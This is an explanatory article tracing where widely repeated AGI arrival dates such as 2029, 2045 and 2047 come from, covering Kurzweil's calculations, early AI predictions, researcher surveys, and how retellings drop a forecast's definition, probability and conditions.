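# Where popular AGI dates come from and how they spread

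## What an AGI date states and how one is traced

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. For decades, futurists, researchers, forecasters and company leaders have published estimates of when it will arrive, and a few of those dates now circulate widely. The years 2029 and 2045 come from futurist books, 2047 from a survey of AI researchers, 2050 from forecasting panels and 2027 from a published scenario. Journalists, politicians and officials repeat them, usually in short forms such as "AGI by 2030".

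The short form of an AGI date gives a year but doesn't define AGI or indicate how likely the forecaster thought that year was, and it often leaves out the forecaster's name. Two people can repeat different years from the same forecast, or give the same year while predicting different events.

### AGI and superintelligence

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collect eight that forecasters and companies use. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which leaves open what tasks count and how many of them make up "most". A stricter definition requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI lab DeepMind,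 has spoken of "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes this wording for leaving out physical tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare AI systems with a well-educated adult, using the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

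Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it in almost the same words. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Musser quotes the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks many people now say AGI when they mean ASI. A system's generality is separate from its capability. A pocket calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Based on this distinction, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI was already here. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser also interviewed, thinks today's systems do not qualify, because they need so much text and computing power.

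People disagree even about whether AGI has already arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "I do think we're there." According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither executive specified a definition or a test, and researchers have no generally accepted test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in another, but the organization behind the puzzles cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a similar, earlier dispute. When a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in a 2023 model, critics largely accepted the team's account of what the model did but disputed whether that counted.

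In *broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers below can sensibly plan for the cloud, but they couldn't name the step at which they entered it. A vague term is good enough for planning, but with one it is hard to judge afterwards whether a forecast for a particular year came true.

A forecaster also has to choose which stage to date. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when people use it widely and when it starts to measurably affect productivity, jobs or security. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until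 2045 may therefore both be right. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* points out that small changes in wording also matter. In surveys of AI researchers, questions about "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor", two closely related milestones, have produced dates more than 60 years apart.

### The five parts of a forecast

A full forecast has five parts: the milestone as its author defined it, the probability attached to the year, any condition the forecast depends on, who made it, and when. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, the median expert, answering in April or May 2026, gave a 50% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2050 that AGI exists. The forecast used a written definition of AGI and assumed that the panel would reach this agreement before 2100.

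People leave most of this out in conversation. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026) lists several things a speaker might mean by "I have a two-year AGI timeline." Made-up numbers show how much these meanings can differ.

### One belief, several years

Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster fixes a definition of AGI and divides 100% among the years in which it might arrive.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
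|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| Later years (a little on each) or never | 45% | |

A set of chances like this, covering every possible outcome, is a probability distribution. Its modal year is the single year with the highest chance, here 2027, though the forecaster still thinks AGI is four times as likely not to arrive that year as to arrive. The median date is the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. It falls in 2030 here, because the running total is 45% at the end of 2029 and passes 50% during the next year. Other percentiles are defined the same way. The 10th percentile is the date by which the chance reaches 10%, about halfway through 2027. If the forecaster puts more than 10% on "never", the total never reaches 90% and there is no 90th percentile.

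Three newspapers could summarize this one table as "AGI most likely in 2027", "Even odds of AGI by 2030" and "One-in-three chance of AGI by end of 2028". A reader who remembered only the years would think that three forecasters disagreed.

The average arrival date is not a usable summary of a forecast, because any chance of "never" makes it infinite or undefined. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* suggests that most people probably mean the median. A commenter replies that they usually think of the mode, and that this tends to make timelines look shorter. The mode tends to be earlier than the median because AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late, which stretches the distribution toward later dates.

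Real forecasts have this shape too. Ord reproduces one by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The modal year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, the 10th percentile is 2027, and the 90th is some year after 2050. Ord thinks almost anyone who heard this summarized as "4 years" would take it to mean between three and five. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes newspapers for confusing the mode with the median by comparing the modal year behind *AI 2027* with a later median date.

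The year also changes if the forecast is conditional, meaning that it assumes something else is true, for example that AGI arrives at all. If 10 of the 45 points in the bottom row of the table stand for "never", the other 90 points cover outcomes in which AGI arrives. Of those 90, 45 fall before the end of 2029, so the conditional median is the end of 2029. With 30 points on "never", it would be the end of 2028. Anyone who repeats such a year without its condition makes AGI sound nearer than the forecaster believes it is, and the error grows with the forecaster's doubt that AGI will arrive.

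The date of the statement matters because people change their minds, and because a forecast shifts as years pass without AGI. Suppose 2027 ends without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else. The forecaster's 20% for 2027 is ruled out, and the remaining 80% must be rescaled to 100%. Since 35 of those 80 points fall in 2028 to 2030, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 drops from 55% to about 44%, and the median date moves past 2030. A journalist could truthfully write that the forecaster had pushed AGI back, even though the forecaster had learned only that AGI didn't arrive in 2027.

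One group may publish several forecasts at once. AI Futures Project, for example, reports its model's output separately from each author's overall judgment, and the forecast years differ.

### Tracing a date

Tracing a date starts with finding its earliest dated statement and writing down the five parts. The next step is to go through the retellings in order and mark which part is missing or changed in each. A retelling is any later statement of the date by someone other than its author, whether in the press, a speech, a report or a law.

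Suppose the forecaster in the invented example publishes the table with a definition of AGI, and a newspaper writes that, according to this forecaster, AGI will most likely come in 2027. The newspaper credits the forecaster and gives the most likely year, but omits the 20% and the definition. A legislator who has read the newspaper then says in a speech that experts expect AGI in 2027, which turns one forecaster into several and the most likely year into the expected year. Finally, an official report cites the speech for the claim that superintelligence will arrive by 2027, which changes the milestone. Each change is small, but no forecaster made the forecast that ends up in the report.

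If the forecaster publishes a new table a year later, that table is a new forecast with its own five parts and should not count as a distortion of the old one.

The history that AI Futures Project compiled of two authors' AGI forecasts is a good model, since most entries give a date, a quotation and a source. The compilers also say where they are guessing. For example, they inferred Kokotajlo's 2018 median of about 2070 from a stated 30% chance by 2040. When a forecast gives only a year, they generally plot it at the middle of that year. However, the entry for November 2020 gives 2030 as Kokotajlo's median for AGI, while the quoted sentence puts a 50% chance on "the point of no return" by 2030, which need not be the same event.

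Tracing also helps to show how many separate forecasts there are, since ten articles that all lead back to one survey add no evidence about AGI beyond the survey itself. Convergence Analysis found that most of the recent median predictions for transformative AI, meaning AI able to change society as much as the industrial revolution did, fell 10 to 40 years ahead. It advised caution about this agreement, partly because of information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others already hold it.

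### Well sourced and right

Whether people reported a date faithfully is separate from whether the date proves accurate. If AGI arrives in 2027, the legislator in the example will still have misreported the forecaster. If it does not, a reporter who wrote "a 20% chance in 2027" will have made no mistake. The forecaster may not have made one either, since the forecast gave an 80% chance that AGI would not arrive that year.

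Readers can already use documents to check whether a forecast was reported faithfully. Checking its accuracy takes longer, and a single outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability was right. A fair check needs many forecasts, since about a fifth of the events that someone gives a 20% chance should happen. This property is called calibration, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for measuring it among the field's main weaknesses. Whether a forecast proves accurate also depends on its milestone. If Huang was right in September 2026, every forecast that puts the same event in a later year is already too late, while forecasts with stricter definitions are still unresolved.

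### Which dates can be traced

A date suits this method if many people repeat it, its origin can be found, and enough retellings survive to compare with the original. The years 2027, 2029, 2045, 2047 and 2050 all qualify.

Choosing cases this way is likely to leave out cautious forecasts, because a wide range is probably harder to repeat than a single year. It also leaves out people who name no year, and Convergence Analysis observed that prominent skeptics of short timelines have often declined to offer dates. The dates that qualify may therefore lean earlier than opinion in the field does. Remarks from private meetings are excluded too, however influential they were. Distorted retellings are likely to be overrepresented because they are easier to find. Authors publish corrections when a newspaper gets them wrong but seldom write anything when it gets them right.

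## 2029 and 2045: dates from futurist books

Both dates come from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. He expects a computer to pass for a human in conversation by 2029. For 2045 he predicts what he calls the Singularity, a vast expansion of human intelligence as people merge with machines. He estimated how much computing the human brain does, projected the falling price of computing forward to find when machines would match it, and allowed extra time for software. Others had been making similar predictions since the 1950s, and writers still misquote or misdate several of the best-known ones.

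### How Kurzweil arrived at 2029

Kurzweil set out the hardware calculation in chapter 6 of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The brain has about 100 billion neurons with roughly 1,000 connections each, and he assumed each connection performs 200 calculations a second, for a total of 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶). In 1997, $2,000 worth of chips designed for neural networks could do about 2 billion such calculations a second, and Kurzweil expected that number to double every year. Twenty-three doublings would multiply it by about 8 million, nearly matching the brain in 2020. He gave 2020 as the year for a $1,000 computer, although halving the price would take one more doubling. For an ordinary personal computer, which does this kind of calculation less efficiently, he gave 2025, adding that he might be off by a year or two.

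A computer as fast as a brain still needs the right software. Kurzweil acknowledged this in the prologue and proposed scanning a brain and copying its circuits, but he did no comparable calculation of how long that would take. The year 2029 seems to come partly from the book's layout, which has separate chapters on life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In the 2019 chapter, an imaginary woman has just judged a Turing test, in which a judge talks with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. She reports that the computer lost, though a few other judges couldn't tell. In the 2029 chapter, computers seem to be passing versions of the test that human and machine authorities accept, "although controversy on this point persists". Taken literally, the two chapters put the first accepted pass between 2019 and 2029.

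In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) explicitly allowed extra time for software. Chapter 3 compared several estimates of the brain's speed. The roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to match the image processing in a small part of the retina. Scaling this up by weight, since the brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the neurons in that part, gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Estimates from simulations of hearing and of the cerebellum came to 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ to be cautious. His price chart showed a personal computer reaching that speed in 2025, but he expected specialized chips and idle computers on the Internet to bring the date forward to about 2020. He wrote that the software would take "about a decade longer".

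A mistake about the brain's speed would delay Kurzweil's date relatively little. He calculated that if the brain needs 1,000 times more computing than he thought, the delay is only about eight years, because computing grows exponentially. Even a billionfold error would add only about 21 years. A mistake about the software could cause a much longer delay. Kurzweil argued that understanding of the brain was also growing exponentially, since the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year. The research group AI Impacts objects in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that he never converted this progress into years, so he did not show that the software would be ready in time. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen also disputed how fast this understanding was growing. The year 2029 therefore depends heavily on a ten-year allowance that Kurzweil supported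 only loosely.

### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

The calculation for 2045 is in the same chapter of the 2005 book, under the heading "Setting a Date for the Singularity". Kurzweil compared the computing capacity the world adds in a year with that of all human brains combined. Ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ calculations a second each give a total of 10²⁶.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ | 10²⁶ |
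| World spending on computing per year | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Capacity added per year | 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ | 10³⁵ |
| Capacity added per year, relative to all human brains | 1 to 1,000 times | 1 billion times |

On these numbers, new machines would match all of humanity by the early 2030s. Kurzweil did not count that as the Singularity, because he thought it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He chose 2045 because by then the capacity added each year would be a billion times all of today's human intelligence.

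AI Impacts finds it unclear why a billionfold increase should be the turning point when matching all of humanity is not. It also points out that Kurzweil counted the computing capacity produced in a year instead of the total in use. With a millionfold threshold, his own growth rates would have put the Singularity about four to seven years earlier. His projections are also slightly inconsistent. Earlier in the chapter he expected $1,000 worth of computing to overtake all human brains by 2050, but in the 2045 calculation it reaches that level in the mid-2040s.

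Kurzweil expected AGI around 2029, not 2045. In WNYC's *The Future Brain*, a radio interview, he described 2045 as the time by which the combined intelligence of people and machines will have grown a billionfold. He attached no probability to either year in these calculations, so readers can't tell from them whether 2029 was his median, his most likely year or a deadline he felt nearly sure of.

Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The publisher summarizes it as predicting that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s. By 2045, according to the same summary, people will connect their brains directly to AI and become a million times more intelligent. In 2005 he also gave the year as 2045 but predicted an increase a thousand times larger, although the two numbers may not measure quite the same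 thing.

Kurzweil has also used 2029 for a prediction unrelated to the Turing test. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a 2024 talk in which he predicted that people who look after their health would reach "longevity escape velocity" by 2029. At that point, medical progress would give them back a full year of life expectancy for every year that passes.

### How 2045 turned into a date for AGI

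Early press coverage was about hardware. *'Human' machines*, a March 1999 review in The Christian Science Monitor, listed the prediction that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's processing power, which was a claim about speed in the book as well.

In February 2011 Time magazine ran Lev Grossman's profile of Kurzweil under the headline *2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal*. The article gave separate dates for human-level computers, by the end of the 2020s, and the Singularity, in 2045. However, the headline linked 2045 to immortality, which plays no part in Kurzweil's calculation of that year.

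The Week then summarized the profile in *TIME's report on our robotic future*, warning in the subheading that "our species may become obsolete by 2045", overtaken by AI. The article defined the Singularity as the point at which machines' progress supersedes that of humans. Kurzweil had described a merger of humans and machines, after which "ours will still be a human civilization", and he expected machines to match people long before it. Anyone who takes the Singularity to mean machines overtaking humans will read 2045 as Kurzweil's date for AGI or superintelligence. It is not clear who first wrote "AGI by 2045", but this summary had already made most of the change from Kurzweil's prediction to that one.

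This error makes Kurzweil sound more cautious than he is. MIT Libraries (2011) avoided it a few months later, describing the book as predicting a reverse-engineered brain by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, Kurzweil calls 2029 "the consistent date I've predicted" for AI to pass a valid Turing test and gives 2045 separately for the Singularity. The article introduces the Singularity forecast as "yet another prediction", though Kurzweil had published it in 2005.

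### The bet with Kapor and Shane Legg's 2028

Kurzweil also bet money on 2029. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, predicted on the website Long Bets that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil bet against him, and each put up $10,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer must do at least as well as two of the people. The bet is the most precise version of the 2029 forecast and specifies much of what the books left open. But it tests only conversation, and many definitions of AGI require more.

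Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has long given a date one year earlier. In 2011 he told the blogger Alexander Kruel that human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no wars or other disasters. In a blog post at the end of that year, he gave a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, again assuming nothing like a nuclear war happened. Both statements were nearly complete forecasts, but people usually repeat only the 2028 date.

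In an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg still gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and said the belief went back to reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2001. The book had persuaded Legg that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. Legg reached 2028 from that premise and did not simply copy Kurzweil's year. But the two dates share an argument, so their closeness is weak evidence that either is right. Kurzweil's reasoning also influenced a founder of one of the companies whose leaders now issue their own dates.

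### Simon, Good and the quotation Minsky denied

Today's forecasters often hear that AI researchers have always been too optimistic. Muehlhauser (2016) investigated this claim for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy by reading many old predictions in their original context. He concluded that some early researchers did expect human-level AI within a couple of decades, and that this optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. He also found that people exaggerate some of the best-known examples.

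The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Writers often date the prediction to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980 rather than 1985. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon also said people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. That isn't conclusive, because comparative advantage depends on which jobs people are relatively best at, and they could keep one even if machines could do every job.

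The mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecasts several times. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. This assumed success within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the year for an explosion of machine-driven science. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any human at every intellectual activity, would arrive before the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate for such a machine was 1994, give or take ten years. Quoting only one of these years leaves out his revisions and the margins he gave.

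The most extreme early prediction may never have been made. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in Life magazine that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Other researchers accused Darrach of inventing quotations, and the article contains mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky was certainly an optimist, though, and had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He later said that he had agreed with a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years, but the earliest evidence of this that Muehlhauser could find is from 1981.

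Many computer scientists were less optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Most early papers on AI gave no date. Muehlhauser suggests that skeptics may have had less reason to write about timing, in which case the surviving predictions would make the field look more optimistic than it was.

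### Moravec and Vinge

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive soon. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. In all three, the forecaster estimated the brain's computing power and projected when computers would reach it, the method Kurzweil later made famous.

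In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ calculations a second. He projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. Kurzweil's 1999 estimate was 2,000 times higher, but he projected that a $1,000 computer would match the brain ten years sooner than Moravec did, because he expected computing to get cheaper much faster.

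The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "Singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In an essay for a 1993 NASA symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge's Singularity is a different event from Kurzweil's. It begins when any intelligence greater than human appears, which Kurzweil expects well before 2045.

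### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in 257 predictions made since 1950. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had collected them. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range. If someone had predicted only superintelligence, or only partial AI, he used that year unchanged. This made the predictions comparable but discarded the differences in their milestones and probabilities.

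In Armstrong and Sotala's study, 21 of the 62 predictions labeled "expert" put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed looked similar. Simon's twenty years falls within this window, and so does Kurzweil's 2029, which was 24 years away when he published his 2005 book. This cluster matches the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, but about two thirds of the predictions fell outside it, and Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster among experts only weak evidence of a preference for such dates. They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI for the end of their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check were within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

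Armstrong and Sotala's most striking conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that showed how each person reached a prediction. Its "expert authority" label covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both the "expert" and "non-expert" groups. Darrach was in the "expert" group, so the Life article that Minsky denounced had apparently been counted as an expert prediction. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

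Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers and futurists gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers did, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. They didn't necessarily know more, since people who already expect AGI soon are probably more likely to work on it or write about it. Armstrong still saw a tendency toward dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "everyone else".

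The mistake does not affect the paper's more general argument for doubting these forecasts, which is that experts predict best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and people who forecast AGI almost never do. Armstrong and Sotala also criticized forecasters who assume that AI will follow once computers are fast enough, without showing that no new ideas are needed. They counted Kurzweil among the minority who at least built models or broke the problem into parts.

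The collection may also be lopsided. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in an edited version came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or the people Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The institute that commissioned the collection had close ties to both the futurists and the website that published most of the interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts in machine learning might have found a fairly different set of predictions.

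## 2040 to 2061: dates from surveys of AI researchers

Most of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied came from people who had volunteered them. Surveys also reach researchers who would never have volunteered a date, and everyone answers similar questions. Since 2012, several teams have asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do people's work. The surveys' dates for a 50% chance of this mostly fall between 2040 and 2061. The survey that produced the best-known recent date, 2047, also produced a date of 2116 for automating every occupation.

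### Müller and Bostrom's 2040

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to 549 people, partly to inform Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They received 170 replies from four groups and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
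| Participants at two AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

Müller and Bostrom avoided the term AGI in their questionnaire because it might have linked the survey to a particular group or opinion. They instead coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can carry out most professions "at least as well as a typical human". Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and they gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

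The average of the 50% answers was much later, 2081, because some people chose very distant years and nobody could choose one in the past. Müller and Bostrom left out anyone who ticked "never", which 4% did for the 50% question and 16.5% for the 90% question.

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2017) doubted that Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents represented AI research, since only 29 were leading AI experts. The largest group had attended an AGI conference, and people who work on AGI may be predisposed to expect it early. In early 2017, Walsh put the same definition to 200 authors from two major AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. Their median dates for a 50% chance were 2061 and 2065. Walsh also surveyed readers of the news site The Conversation, whose median was 2039, so Müller and Bostrom's respondents had answered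 more like the public than like Walsh's experts.

The choice of respondents probably explains only part of this gap. Even the most-cited authors in the earlier survey gave 2050, 11 years before the date from Walsh's AI experts. Only 29 of them replied, so this difference could be chance. The questionnaires also differed. Müller and Bostrom let people pick any year up to 5000, while Walsh offered six dates from 2025 to 2100, plus "after 2100" and "never".

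Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, had tested a similar suspicion in 2016 by polling Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Walsh reports that 80 replied. Asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never. These answers are hard to compare with those from other surveys because the milestone was more advanced than HLMI and "more than 25 years" covers any date after 2041.

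### Surveys of machine learning authors from 2016 to 2023

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who found the mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's paper, has led a series of surveys that avoids Walsh's objection by inviting published researchers. For the first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2015. Of these, 352 (21%) replied.

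They also made HLMI harder to reach by requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The same people should give later dates for this definition than for Müller and Bostrom's. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They received 524 replies, a 20% response rate, but used only 296 in the forecasts, mainly because 214 people had skipped those questions. They defined "human-level" machine intelligence as machines being able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The date for a 50% chance was 2060, almost the same as in 2016, even though this milestone sounds easier than doing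 every task.

They also asked the 2016 respondents the original question again. For the 49 whose answers they could match, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant in such a small group.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which expanded from two publication venues to six. The date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

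| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Machines must be able to do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| 2017 (Walsh) | 301 experts | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |
| 2019 | 524 (20%) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid person | 2060 |
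| 2022 | 738 (17%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |

Most people in the AI Impacts surveys saw only some of the questions, so the 2047 date comes from 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents. The same forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

### How individual answers become 2047

Each respondent to the 2023 survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues then calculated the 2047 date from these answers in three steps.

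1. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, to estimate that person's probability for every other year. They used the gamma distribution, whose curve starts at zero and climbs toward 100%.
2. For each year, they averaged the probabilities from everyone's curves.
3. They found the year in which this average reached 50%.

An average can reach 50% without anyone believing that the odds are even. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 45% and 10%. Their average is 50%, even though they disagree widely.

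The actual answers were also far apart. Adamczewski (2024) reanalyzed the 2023 data for AI Impacts in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among people asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% gave answers from 7 to 50 years away, or roughly 2030 to 2073. The narrow band around the average in the published chart shows only how precisely the survey measured that average, though a casual reader could mistake it for the range of opinion. The band shrank in 2023 because more people replied, although they agreed no more than before.

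The curves also add some distortion. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through two of a person's points but often misses the third. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent a belief that HLMI may never come. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues replaced answers of "never" with 100 million years.

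These problems have little effect on the headline date. Adamczewski tried curves that pass through all three points and found that the combined forecast barely changed. The averaging method has a larger effect, mostly on the early and late parts of the forecast. Zhang and colleagues took the median of each curve parameter instead of averaging probabilities. Applying their method to the 2016 answers moved the 50% date only from 2061 to 2058.

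### Asking for a year or for a probability

The form of the question has a much larger effect. AI Impacts randomly split its respondents into two halves. It gave one half three probabilities and asked for the matching years, and gave the other half three time spans and asked for the matching probabilities. Someone with a settled forecast could answer either version from the same beliefs.

Adamczewski's tables of the unprocessed 2023 answers show how differently the two halves responded. These are the median answers about HLMI.

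| Asked for a number of years | | Asked for a probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
| 50% chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

Respondents asked for a year typically put the 50% chance 20 years away, in 2043. Those asked for probabilities typically gave only a 30% chance by 2043 and 50% by 2063, so 2047 was not the typical answer of either group.

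Grace and colleagues averaged the curves in each group and got 17 years (2040) from the first and 34 years (2057) from the second. They don't know which version produces better forecasts, so they gave the two equal weight. The 2047 date depends on that decision as well as on what researchers believe.

Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, which tends to produce earlier dates. Their survey, which gave 2040, also differed in sample and definition from the 2016 survey, which gave 2061. The 21-year gap therefore does not establish that researchers had become more cautious.

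The 13-year shift from 2022 to 2023 is better evidence that researchers really changed their minds, because AI Impacts asked both versions of the question in both years. Even the later of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 37 years from 2022. The new venues did not cause the shift, because respondents who had published at the two original conferences had very similar opinions to everyone else.

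### Tasks or occupations

AI Impacts asked a second question about much the same event. "Full automation of labor" (FAOL) is the point at which people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. As with HLMI, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore jobs that inherently require a human, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible, not what employers adopt.

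In all three surveys, the dates for a 50% chance of HLMI and of FAOL were more than 60 years apart. Yet FAOL should arrive at about the same time as HLMI, or earlier, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do.

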